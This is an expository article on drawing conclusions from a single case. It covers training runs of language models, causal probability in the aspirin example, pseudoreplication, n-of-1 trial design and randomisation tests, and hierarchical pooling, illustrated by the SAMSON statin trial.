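# Inference from a single case: cosmology, geology, climate, evolution, n-of-1 trials and the single training run

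## What a single case is and what can be asked of it

Inference from a single case means drawing conclusions about a system whose history researchers can observe only once. Cosmologists have one visible sky, and they call the resulting uncertainty cosmic variance. Climate scientists have one record of Earth's temperature. Mankovich, Gavrilov and Camps-Valls (2026) point out in *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* that nobody can rerun the past climate from different starting conditions or with different amounts of greenhouse gas. A doctor may treat hundreds of patients with a chronic disease, but each patient has only one medical history. More recently, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) write in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that artificial intelligence developers now make design decisions at a scale where they can train a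 model only once.

A few terms apply to all four examples. A case is the whole system that has the history: the universe, the planet, the patient, the AI model's training. A unit is a part of a case that someone can treat and measure separately, such as a week on a drug or one document in a model's training data. A replicate is another, independent outcome of the same process. A realization is the one outcome that a partly random process produced. Earth's temperature record is a realization. The warm and cool years would have come at different times if the weather in 1850 had been slightly different, even with the same sun, volcanoes and emissions. A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same case if one thing had been different.

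### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is the complete process that turns data, code and random choices into one such model. The developers first choose the size and layout of the model, the mix of text, the rule for adjusting the weights and the size of each adjustment. The software then fills the weights with random numbers and takes a batch of text. The model predicts each fragment of the text from what comes before. The software expresses the error as a number called the loss and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. It repeats this with new batches for a very large number of steps, saving a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals. Further rounds of training, on conversations and on tasks with rewards, usually follow.

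Two things in this process are random by design: the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a random number generator, and a number called the seed fixes its output. The same seed does not guarantee the same model. Computers round when they add, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and processors working in parallel do not always combine their partial sums in the same order. *The FID Lottery* (2026) isolated this hardware effect in an image-generating model by training it 24 times with every seed held fixed. Tiny differences can matter because each training step builds on the last. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a result by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. Only studies with many seeds can measure how far such models differ in ways that a user would notice.

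Developers do the largest training runs only once because they are so expensive. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run, at about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at roughly 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A smaller or cheaper run used as evidence about a larger one is called a proxy run. In a podcast remark quoted in Transformer's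 *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described the large run as a bet that a company places after such experiments.

"Once" therefore describes the largest training runs of the day, but it does not stay true of runs of any given size. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a laboratory with computing power equal to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips could carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time, and OpenAI had more than that by the end of 2025. Cost does not fully explain single runs either, since some seem to be more a habit than a necessity. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is usually far cheaper than building one from nothing, but *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) found that only 3 of 198 randomly chosen descriptions of fine-tuned models gave results from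 more than one run. None gave the rate at which runs fail.

### Three questions about one recovery

Suppose a newly trained model turns out to be unusually good at chess. We can ask whether the chess games in its training data caused this, whether running the same recipe again would produce another strong player, and whether other models trained on chess games will play well. The first question is about the cause in this case, the second about a rerun of it, and the third about other cases. An answer to one doesn't necessarily answer the others, though people often treat it as if it did.

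*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who has a headache, takes aspirin and recovers. A very large randomised trial, on people who respond much as Ann does, found that 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. These figures are all the guidance another person like Ann needs when deciding whether to take aspirin, because they give that person's chances of recovery with and without it.

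To define what it means for aspirin to have cured Ann, statisticians give each person two potential outcomes, the result with the treatment and the result without it. The aspirin caused Ann's recovery if she would recover with it and would not have recovered without it. We can observe only one of these outcomes, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. The trial measures how common each outcome is in a group, but not how the two outcomes are paired in each person. The table gives two populations that would produce the same trial result.

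| How the person responds | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with aspirin | 18% | 30% |
| Recovers either way | 12% | 0% |
| Recovers only without aspirin | 0% | 12% |
| Does not recover either way | 70% | 58% |

In both populations, 30% recover with aspirin and 12% without. In population A, 18 of every 30 people who take aspirin and recover owe their recovery to it, so the probability that aspirin cured Ann is 0.6. In population B, all 30 do, so the probability is 1. The trial cannot distinguish between these populations or any mixture of them, and a larger trial would not help. The trial shows only that the probability is from 0.6 to 1.

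If the treated recover RR times as often as the untreated, the probability of causation is at least 1 − 1/RR, which for Ann is 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6. Courts sometimes use the rule that a ratio above 2 proves causation on the balance of probabilities, and the rule is sound under the assumptions of the example. A ratio below 2 does not disprove causation by the same standard, because the guaranteed minimum falls below one half but the true probability may still be higher, as *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) also stresses.

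This reasoning assumes exchangeability, which means that before anyone sees the outcomes, Ann and the people in the trial could swap places without changing what we expect. The assumption would fail for an onlooker who knew only that Ann chose to take a pill, since that choice suggests a bad headache. Data on people who choose for themselves can then help. Dawid and colleagues give an example, using a result of Tian and Pearl. In a hypothetical survey of people who decide about aspirin the way Ann does, 12% of everyone surveyed took no aspirin and recovered. The trial showed that 12% of everyone would recover without aspirin. The people who took none account for that whole 12%, so nobody who took the pill would have recovered without it, and the aspirin certainly cured Ann. Data about groups can therefore occasionally settle a single case, but here that required survey data as well as trial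 data, and the two percentages happened to match.

A rerun gives Ann the pill again but lets chance vary, whereas the counterfactual removes only the pill and leaves everything else as it was, including her luck that day. If the state of Ann's body fully determines her response, she recovers in every rerun. If everybody who takes aspirin has a 30% chance of recovery, regardless of the state of their body, she recovers in about three reruns out of ten. The trial's recovery rate would be 30% either way, and Ann's one recovery does hardly more to distinguish the two possibilities.

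Questions about a cause also need a stated alternative. If Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken none, taken three, or wrapped a wet towel round her head instead, and the answer may differ for each. Similarly, without the chess games, the chess-playing model might have trained on less text or on other text in their place. One cause also does not rule out another. In another example from Dawid and colleagues, a man who has smoked for 20 years and lives beside a busy road develops lung cancer. The probability that smoking caused it and the probability that polluted air caused it can add up to more than 1.

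For training runs, König and colleagues define the effect of changing a recipe ψ by a treatment *a* as

τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) the outcome without it, and E an average over whatever chance the recipe leaves open. This is the quantity that a developer choosing a recipe wants to know. But it is an average over possible runs. It can be large even though the change made no difference to the one model that exists, just as aspirin can help people in general without having cured Ann.

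### Why many measurements are not many replicates

A single case can yield enormous amounts of data, but many measurements of one case are not a large sample of cases. The sky has millions of measurable patches, a patient can wear a monitor that takes a reading every second, and a training run produces a loss value at every step. Counting dependent observations like these as replicates is called pseudoreplication. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) illustrates the mistake with mice. A researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice could weigh the brains of five males and five females once each, or those of one male and one female five times each. Both designs give ten numbers, but the second cannot answer the question because it includes only one mouse of each sex.

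Pseudoreplication is common even where official guidance exists. Lazic and colleagues examined 200 animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. They found correct replication in 22%, pseudoreplication in 46%, and too little information to judge in 32%. They give three conditions for a genuine replicate: the experimenter assigns each unit to its treatment independently, applies the treatment to each unit independently, and keeps the units from influencing one another. What counts as a replicate therefore depends on the question rather than the size of the object. Separate weeks in one patient's life can qualify if the doctor assigns the drug to weeks at random and the conclusion concerns only that patient. Even a hundred species may not be genuine replicates, because shared ancestry makes relatives alike.

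The last condition fails when treating one unit changes the outcome of another, which statisticians call interference. Training runs are highly prone to interference because every document acts on the same set of weights. König and colleagues observe that training on one document alters the weights the model then uses to process the next. A run on a billion documents is therefore not a billion separate experiments, though it may still support careful comparisons between large groups of documents.

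When the dependence takes the form of a record in which neighbouring values resemble each other, one can calculate how much information is lost. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones in hand. Take *n* values, each with variance σ², and suppose that neighbours have correlation ρ, values two steps apart ρ², values three steps apart ρ³ and so on. With independent values the variance of the average would be σ²/n. The correlations inflate it by a factor of 1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …), as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives, and for this pattern the factor comes to (1+ρ)/(1−ρ). Setting the inflated variance equal to that of a smaller independent sample gives the approximation that *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses:

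n_eff ≈ n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ).

Suppose a developer measures some property at 1,000 checkpoints and finds a correlation of 0.99 between neighbours. Then n_eff ≈ 1,000 × 0.01/1.99, or about 5, so the checkpoints estimate the average about as precisely as five independent ones would. This short formula assumes that the record is much longer than the time over which its values stay correlated. The exact variance in *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) gives a similar result of 5.6 for the same numbers. At a correlation of 0.999, the short formula gives 0.5, which is less than one observation, while the exact calculation gives 1.4.

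The calculation also assumes that the property fluctuates around a steady level. Loss falls steeply early in training, so the formula suits only a late stretch where it has levelled off. More important, all five observations come from one run, so they contain no information about how much another run would differ. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained a small language model, GPT-2, on 10,000 simple English sentences, and trained further copies on altered versions of them, with one run per version. The final loss was 0.83 for ordinary English and 1.81 for sentences in reverse word order. They calculated error ranges from the steps within each run, and warned that these cannot substitute for the variation between runs. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to the random seed, and a narrower one in the same direction appeared on a larger body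 of text. In another altered version, the position of the negation depended on the number of words in the sentence. The loss was almost double that of ordinary English on the small dataset, but on the larger one the final loss was 3% lower. With one run each, nobody can tell whether that 3% difference is due to chance.

### Weighing explanations of one outcome

Where replicates are missing, investigators often compare rival explanations of the one outcome they have. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should shift the balance between two hypotheses, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

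odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose a patient develops a rash, and a doctor thinks a virus is four times as likely to be the cause as a new drug. The odds for the drug are 1 to 4. The doctor then notices that the rash has a pattern found in 60% of drug rashes and 10% of viral ones. The likelihood ratio is 6, and multiplying the odds by it gives 6 to 4, so the probability that the drug is responsible rises from 20% to 60%.

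The 60% and the 10% came from other patients. In cosmology or geology, such figures more often come from a physical model, and the conclusion is then only as good as the model. Dependence is a problem here too, because we can multiply the ratios from separate findings only if the findings are independent under each hypothesis. A doctor who took five photographs of the same rash and counted each as a new finding would multiply by 6 five times and arrive at odds of 1,944 to 1 in favour of the drug.

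## Repeated treatments within one patient or subject

The doctor assessing the rash had to rely on percentages from other patients. If a condition lasts for months and a treatment works quickly, a doctor can instead gather evidence from the patient by giving the treatment, stopping it and giving it again. Doctors call the formal version an n-of-1 trial. Psychologists and education researchers have a wider family of such methods, called single-case designs.

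### How an n-of-1 trial works

Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues described randomised trials in individual patients in *Determining Optimal Therapy* (1986). Their interest had been prompted by a man with poorly controlled asthma. He was taking theophylline, a drug that opens the airways, along with an inhaler and the steroid prednisone, and his doctors wanted to know whether the theophylline was helping. They gave him theophylline for one period and a placebo for another, in random order, then repeated the pair. Neither he nor his doctor knew which he was taking, and he recorded his symptoms in a diary. After the second pair of periods, he ended the trial because the answer seemed clear to him. His symptoms had been much worse on theophylline. Mirza, Punja and colleagues add in *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (2017) that he stayed better without the drug, even on a lower dose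 of steroids.

Doctors usually try out a drug on a patient by prescribing it and asking later whether it helped. A patient who says yes may have been getting better anyway, or may say so because they expected to improve. In 1800 John Haygarth, a doctor in Bath, published a test of the metal "tractors" that people were using to treat rheumatism. He compared them with wooden imitations and showed that the benefit came from the patients' imagination.

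AHRQ's *Design and Implementation of N-of-1 Trials*, a 2014 guide from the US government's health research agency, illustrates the steps with an invented patient, Mr. J, who has had a dry cough for two months. He and his doctor want to compare two antihistamines, diphenhydramine and cetirizine. They agree in advance to record his rating of the cough, his wife's rating of it at night, and how sleepy he feels during the day. The trial lasts eight weeks, with four weeks on each drug in a balanced order. A pharmacist puts both drugs into identical capsules. At the end, they compare the scores for the two drugs, and Mr. J decides whether less coughing is worth more drowsiness.

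Blinding, or hiding the drug's identity, is especially important when the patient does the scoring and has a stake in the result. Mirza and colleagues mention seven patients who seemed to get muscle pain from statins, which lower cholesterol. N-of-1 trials found no symptoms due to the statin in any of them, so they could keep taking it. AHRQ does make an allowance for expectations when a patient does better on one pill because of its colour. The improvement is a real benefit to that patient for as long as it lasts, although it would be a bias in a study meant to guide the treatment of other people.

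The method suits only some illnesses. The condition has to be chronic and fairly stable, because an infection that clears up in a week leaves no time for a second period. The treatment has to act quickly and wear off quickly. Methotrexate, for example, works so slowly against rheumatoid arthritis that everyone involved could lose patience before a trial ended. There must also be a symptom or a reliable marker, such as blood pressure, to measure. Doctors should not switch treatments on and off experimentally in a patient who might have a stroke during the trial.

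### Time trends and carryover

A patient's condition can drift during a trial for reasons unrelated to the drugs, such as the end of the hay fever season. Suppose Mr. J's two drugs, A and B, work equally well, but his cough is getting better anyway. The table shows how many points better B would seem than A under four treatment orders that AHRQ discusses. In the middle column, his score improves by one point a week. In the last column, the improvement starts slowly and speeds up, reaching the same total of eight points in the eighth week.

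| Order of the eight weeks | Steady improvement | Accelerating improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AAAABBBB | 4 | 4.5 |
| ABABABAB | 1 | 1.1 |
| ABBAABBA | 0 | −0.25 |
| ABBABAAB | 0 | 0 |

Strict alternation still favours B, because B always comes second. The last order cancels both kinds of drift, although more complicated kinds could still bias the result. Tossing a coin for the order within each pair of weeks makes the bias zero on average, whatever form the drift takes, but a particular series of tosses can still come out as ABABABAB. AHRQ recommends a fixed, balanced order when there are fewer than about four pairs and the doctor has a good idea of the likely trend, and a random order otherwise.

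Carryover is the effect of an earlier treatment that persists into a later period. Suppose a drug lowers pain by 2 points and a patient alternates weekly between the drug and placebo. If the effect lasts for two days after the final dose, the patient gets the benefit on two of the seven placebo days. This improves the placebo week's average by 0.57 points and shrinks the drug's apparent effect to 1.43. If the drug also takes two days to start working, the apparent effect falls to 0.86, less than half of the true one. When both treatments are active, carryover can also exaggerate the difference between them, because when a strong drug follows a weaker one, the weaker drug's remaining effect adds to its own. The worst case is a treatment that permanently cures the patient in its first period. Every later placebo period then looks as good as the treatment, so the treatment appears useless.

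The usual remedy is a washout, a gap without treatment between periods, but it takes time and may leave the patient in pain. AHRQ gives the example of a first drug that takes three days to wear off and a second that takes two days to reach full effect. With a three-day washout, five days pass before the scores reflect only the second drug at full effect. If the drugs do not interact badly, the patient can switch directly, so both processes run at once and only three days are lost. The analyst can ignore the scores from those days. In the pain example, leaving out the first two days of every week restores the full 2 points.

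Published reports of n-of-1 trials often leave it unclear whether anyone considered these problems. Shamseer, Sampson and colleagues (2015), in *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015*, cite a review of 100 such reports. Of these, 91% gave no information on whether the investigators had assessed carryover, and 97% gave none on whether they had assessed effects of the period itself. Of the 71 reports that described their trials as randomised, only 30% included an explanation of how the investigators produced the random order. The CENT rules adapt CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting clinical trials, to trials in one patient. Their 25 items, with 44 sub-items, cover details such as the number and length of the periods, any washout, and how the analysis dealt with carryover.

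### The randomisation test

Choosing the order by coin toss also provides a statistical test. Suppose a patient goes through five pairs of periods and the drug does nothing. The pain score in each period would then have been the same whichever pill the patient had taken, and the coin would have determined only which scores were labelled "drug" and which "placebo". Each pair has two possible orders, so the five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible orders, all equally likely. We can calculate the drug's apparent advantage under each of the 32, and the p-value is the proportion of these results that are at least as large as the one observed.

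Suppose pain was lower on the drug by 2.1, 0.8, 1.5 and 1.9 points in four of the pairs and higher by 0.3 in the fifth, for a total advantage of 6.0. Swapping the labels in a pair reverses the sign of its difference. Only one of the other 31 possible labellings gives a total this large, the one that swaps just the fifth pair and brings the total to 6.6. So p = 2/32, or about 0.06. If pain had been lower on the drug in all five pairs, p would have been 1/32, or about 0.03.

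With five pairs, the p-value cannot fall below 1/32, however well the drug works. In general, *k* pairs allow 2^k treatment orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2^k. Four pairs therefore cannot reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. These p-values are one-sided, which assumes the investigator is looking only for a benefit. If harm would also count as a finding, they double, and five pairs are too few as well.

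Taking more measurements within each period does not lower the smallest possible p-value. AHRQ describes a trial with six two-week periods and a daily pain score, which produces 84 scores. But if the periods come in pairs, there are only three coin tosses, and p cannot fall below 1/8. The daily scores are still useful because they make each period's average more precise. The coin tosses assigned treatments to whole periods, so the periods are the replicates, and treating the 84 days as replicates would be pseudoreplication. The test does not require the scores to be independent from day to day or the patient's condition to be steady, because if the drug does nothing, the scores, including any drift, would be the same under every order of treatments.

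By this standard the asthma trial proved very little. Two pairs have four possible orders, so p could not have been lower than 1/4. The calculation also does not allow for a patient who decides when to stop. The better reasons to believe the result are that the difference was large and that the man stayed well after he stopped taking the drug.

The test also leaves open how large the effect is, for which investigators usually fit a model. One that AHRQ suggests is

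y_t = α + βt + γX_t + ε_t,

where y_t is the score at time *t*, α a starting level and β the drift per unit of time. X_t is 1 on the treatment and 0 on the control, so γ is the effect of the treatment. The errors ε_t may be correlated with their neighbours. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2024), in *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology*, favour a Bayesian analysis of such models, as AHRQ does. Its result can take the form of a 75% probability that drug A relieves this patient's pain better than drug B. A patient who has to take one of the two anyway can reasonably act on that, even with a p-value far above 0.05. It would be weak grounds for starting a drug with serious side effects.

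### Reversal and multiple-baseline designs

In 1676 Richard Wiseman, surgeon to King Charles II, reported that he had given laced stockings to a patient with swollen legs. The swelling went down. Then somebody persuaded the patient that the stockings might be harmful, and he took them off. His legs swelled again and developed ulcers. Wiseman waited six weeks for the ulcers to heal and put the stockings back on, and the patient recovered. Behavioural researchers plan this sequence in advance and call it a reversal or ABAB design, where A stands for a phase without the treatment and B for one with it. If the effect appears with the treatment, goes away without it and then returns, any rival explanation has to involve something that changed at the same three moments.

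The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, requires a single-case study to have at least three opportunities to demonstrate the effect, at different times. Tanious and Onghena (2019) explain in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* that each change of phase offers one, so an AB design has one, ABA has two, and ABAB is the shortest phase design to qualify. Each phase also needs at least three measurements, and at least five for the highest rating.

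Tanious and Onghena apply the design to data on a 35-year-old woman who was restless and had memory problems after a brain injury. Her therapists alternated between standard occupational therapy and a newer approach based on the stages of processing information. They measured how well she performed tasks on six days in each of the four phases, and her average scores were 30%, 64%, 54% and 86%. The score rose both times the newer therapy began. When it stopped, the score fell but stayed well above its original level. She may have kept some of what she had learned, which would be carryover, or she may have been recovering from the injury anyway.

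A randomisation test can also be used when treatments are given in phases. If each of the four phases must last at least three days, 12 of the 24 days are left over, and these can be divided among the phases in 455 ways. Tanious and Onghena get p = 1/455 because none of the other 454 schedules would have given as large a difference between the therapies as the real one. They chose this set of schedules to illustrate the method, and the p-value would be valid only for a study that had drawn its schedule at random from the 455 before it began.

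Some treatments cannot be undone. A child who has learned to read does not forget how when the lessons stop, and a model's weights retain the effects of its training data, which is why experiments within a training run randomise the documents instead. In a multiple-baseline design, researchers start the treatment at different times. A teacher might record how much homework three pupils finish and introduce a reward scheme for one in week 4, another in week 7 and the last in week 10. If each pupil improves only when the scheme starts for them, a new head teacher or the approach of the holidays is unlikely to be the cause. To get all the evidence from a single case, researchers can use three behaviours of one child as the baselines, or the same behaviour in class, in the playground and at home.

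*Power of a randomization test in a single case multiple baseline AB* describes two ways to randomize a multiple baseline study. Researchers can randomly assign people to the baselines or randomly draw the starting dates. There are only six ways to assign three pupils to three baselines, so random assignment alone can't give a p-value below 1/6. If the teacher draws each pupil's date separately from five possible ones, there are 5³ = 125 combinations.

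Version 4.0 of the Clearinghouse's handbook (2017) required six phases in a multiple-baseline study, again with three measurements in each to pass and five for the highest rating. Harris, Stevenson and Kauffman (2019), in *Negative Effects of Minimum Requirements for Data Points in Multiple Baseline Designs*, objected that such minimums were making good research harder to produce. Longer baselines delay help for pupils, most of all for the last to start. The Clearinghouse published a new version of the handbook in 2022.

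A more basic objection is that many researchers judge the results of these designs by looking at a graph, which can mislead. AHRQ shows a graph of simulated data from six pairs of periods. In the simulation, treatment B had a constant advantage over A and all the scores rose over time, but by chance B seems to start out better and then lose its advantage.

Another problem arises when researchers look at the baseline before deciding when to start treatment. Suppose a child averages five tantrums a week, with some random variation, and the therapist steps in after a bad spell of eight a week. The next few weeks will probably average about five again even if the therapy does nothing. Choosing the start date this way also rules out an ordinary randomisation test, which requires the date to be drawn at random without regard to the scores.

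The effect may also spread from one baseline to another, which is a form of interference. A child who earns rewards for sharing at school may begin to share at home weeks before the scheme starts there. The graph then looks the same as if an outside event had improved the child's behaviour everywhere. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing behaviours or settings that are largely unrelated, but they have to guess in advance which those are.

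### Whether n-of-1 trials improve care

After the asthma trial, the team at McMaster University in Canada offered n-of-1 trials to other doctors' patients. In two years they completed 57 trials, of which 88% gave a definite answer, and 39% of the doctors changed their plans as a result. The service later closed as doctors lost interest, and a similar one at the University of Washington ran out of money. Figures like McMaster's do not measure whether patients ended up healthier than they would have with ordinary care. To find that out, researchers have to randomise a group of patients, giving some an n-of-1 trial and the others their usual treatment.

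The PREEMPT study tested n-of-1 trials for chronic pain in muscles, bones and joints. In *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials*, Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues (2018) assigned 108 patients in northern California to n-of-1 trials and 107 to usual care. With a clinician's help, each patient in the first group chose two treatments to compare. The choices included painkillers, massage and meditation, so blinding was impossible. A phone app set the order of treatments, signalled when to switch and collected daily reports of pain and side effects. The trials lasted from 4 to 12 weeks.

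Six months after the start, pain was interfering less with daily life in both groups. The n-of-1 group had improved by 1.36 points more, on a scale from 41 to 78, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.91 points better to 0.19 points worse (p = 0.09). This result is consistent with a small benefit but not with a large one. Patients in the n-of-1 group reported having more say in decisions about their medication, and 88% thought the app could help people like them.

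A later analysis, Kravitz, Marois and colleagues' *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* (2021), suggests why the trials made so little difference. It covered 87 patients who finished their trials and reported their preferences before and after. Only 24% had a statistically clear difference in pain between the two treatments. The share rose to 63% when a pain difference of any size counted, as long as three of five other outcomes, such as sleep and fatigue, favoured the same treatment. By the strict definition, three patients had results that clearly contradicted their original preference, and none of them switched to the other treatment. About three quarters of the patients with unclear results still had a definite preference afterwards. The earlier published trials described in AHRQ's guide were more encouraging, with fewer than 10% of patients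 choosing treatments that went against their results.

Other studies provide little evidence that n-of-1 trials lead to better outcomes than usual care. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) found 12 trials that compared the two, eight of them with published results. Only one showed a benefit in its main outcome, which was how acceptable parents found a drug for attention deficit disorder. That trial was not truly randomised, because the children's doctors referred them to different clinics, one of which routinely used n-of-1 trials. The largest study, I-STOP-AFib, recruited 446 people with an irregular heartbeat through the internet. Those who did n-of-1 trials had fewer episodes, but this was a secondary outcome, and nearly 30% of the participants dropped out. Most of the studies were too small to detect a modest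 benefit. Guyatt himself co-wrote a chapter (Mirza, Vohra and colleagues, 2021) which concludes that the few small randomised comparisons have not demonstrated important benefits over conventional care.

None of this counts against the method's logic, because an n-of-1 trial can correctly identify the better of two treatments and still do the patient little good if the treatments hardly differ or the patient would have found the better one anyway.

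### The same patient later, and other patients

If Ann tossed a coin to decide whether to take aspirin for each of her next hundred headaches, she could measure her own recovery rates with and without the drug. She would no longer have to assume that she responds like the people in somebody else's trial. The two rates would show aspirin's average effect on her headaches, but she could not observe the same headache both with and without aspirin. If she recovered from 30% of headaches with aspirin and 12% without, the probability that aspirin had cured a particular headache that went away after she took it could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.

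To use the result next year, she also has to assume that her future headaches are exchangeable with those in the trial. That is reasonable for a stable condition, but less so as the disease progresses, the body grows used to the drug or the doctor adds other medicines. The asthma patient's continued improvement was some evidence for this assumption. Follow-up figures from a national service in Australia are harder to interpret because they describe what patients and doctors decided, and a patient may abandon a drug that still works. Twelve months after the trials, patients' treatment still agreed with the result in about 70% of trials for attention deficit disorder, 45% for osteoarthritis and 32% for nerve pain. Repeating one or two pairs of the original periods would test the assumption directly.

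A positive result is much weaker evidence about other people than about the person tested. According to *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments*, a randomisation test supports a tentative conclusion about cause and effect, but not a conclusion about a population. The asthma trial gave evidence that theophylline can make an asthmatic worse, but not of how often that happens, and taking other patients off the drug because of it would have been a mistake. Konigorski and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which exercise changes an index of insulin sensitivity by 14 units on average, with a standard deviation of 42 between people. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, about 37% of people respond in the opposite direction to the average. Investigators cannot estimate that spread from a trial in one person, however long, so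 they have to combine trials from several people.

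## Pooling single cases, and one large case with many smaller ones

Combining n-of-1 trials shows how much people differ in their response to a treatment, and can improve the estimate of each person's response. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) distinguishes "no pooling", which analyses every patient separately, from "partial pooling", in which each patient's estimate draws on the others. Statisticians usually use a hierarchical model for partial pooling.

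### How a hierarchical model works

The model has two levels. Each case has a true effect θ, which comes from a bell-shaped population of effects with mean μ and spread τ. Investigators observe only an estimate *y*, which differs from θ by a random error of typical size σ:

θ ~ Normal(μ, τ²),  y ~ Normal(θ, σ²).

Suppose the investigators already know μ. They then have two guesses at the effect in one particular case. The case's own estimate is typically wrong by σ, and the group mean is typically wrong by τ, because that is how far cases tend to lie from the mean. If they give the first guess a weight *w* and the second the remaining 1 − w, the expected squared error is

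w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ².

This is smallest when wσ² = (1 − w)τ², which gives

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Suppose a drug lowers a patient's pain by 8 points in her own trial, with an error of 4, and its effects in other patients average 2 points with a spread of 3. The weight on her own data is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, so the pooled estimate is 0.36 × 8 + 0.64 × 2, or about 4.2. Its error is √(9 × 16/25) = 2.4. Statisticians call this pull towards the average "shrinkage". It makes sense because small effects are more common than large ones in this population, so a result of 8 is more likely to be a smaller effect plus good luck than a larger effect plus bad luck.

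Shrinkage reduces the error on average across patients, but not for every patient. If her true effect were 11, three spreads above the mean, pooling would raise her typical error from 4 to 5.9.

Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, analyses a simulated asthma trial with 12 patients. Most of them tried two treatments in three pairs of periods, and the outcome was how much air they could breathe out in one second. The observed advantage of treatment B ranged from 50 ml in one patient to 348 ml in another, but chance could explain most of that variation. The estimate of τ was 37 ml, against an error of 91 ml for a patient with three pairs. The weight on such a patient's own data is therefore about 0.14, and the range shrinks to 174 to 216 ml.

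An analysis can also pool patients' data to estimate the noise without pooling the treatment effects. Three pairs give such a poor estimate of one patient's variability that a 95% confidence interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors either way. When Senn estimated the variability from all the patients together, 2.1 standard errors were enough. This assumes that the patients' scores are about equally noisy, but allows the treatment to affect each patient differently.

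For *n* patients with *k* pairs of periods each, the variance of the estimated population mean is

τ²/n + s²/(nk),

where s² is the variance of the difference within one pair. Extra pairs reduce only the second term. Konigorski and colleagues accordingly recommend recruiting more people for shorter trials if responses vary more between people than within them, and fewer people for longer trials if the reverse is true. The formula also treats the patients as a random sample from a population. As Senn points out, patients in trials are not such a sample, and it is hard to say which population they could represent.

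### The SAMSON statin trial

Many people give up statins because of side effects, yet in blinded trials with more than 80,000 participants, symptoms were no more common on statins than on placebo. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, investigated this with a series of n-of-1 trials called SAMSON. They recruited 60 people who had abandoned statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Each person received 12 bottles, one a month for a year, in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. The patients scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day on a phone app, and could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill. Forty-nine people completed the year.

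The average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. Chance could easily explain the difference of 0.9 between statin and placebo (p = 0.39), but not the difference between taking tablets and taking none. Most of the extra symptoms were therefore due to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. The months without tablets were essential to this conclusion, because otherwise the symptoms on placebo might have been aches that the patients had all the time.

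Individual patients differed widely. One had almost no symptoms all year, another had severe symptoms with or without tablets, and a third felt worse on tablets of either kind. In a later article, *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) pointed to patient 43 as someone whose symptoms may have been caused by the statin itself.

The investigators had planned to calculate a "nocebo ratio" for each patient, dividing the extra symptoms on placebo by the extra symptoms on the statin. Some patients had no more symptoms on the statin than without tablets, so the calculation involved dividing by numbers close to zero. The individual ratios averaged 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7. On a statistician's advice, the investigators pooled the scores before dividing and got 0.90. This figure describes the group, and does not mean that 90% of any particular patient's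 symptoms came from the nocebo effect.

The individual results may still have been useful to the patients. Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again, although none had intended to when they joined. The trial had no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds anyway.

### Few cases and hidden subgroups

The right amount of shrinkage depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from a few cases. In Senn's example, a test for differences between patients gave p = 0.32, but this does not show that the patients were alike. His figures imply a 95% confidence interval for τ from 0 to about 140 ml, so the right weight on a patient's own three pairs could be anything from 0 to 0.7.

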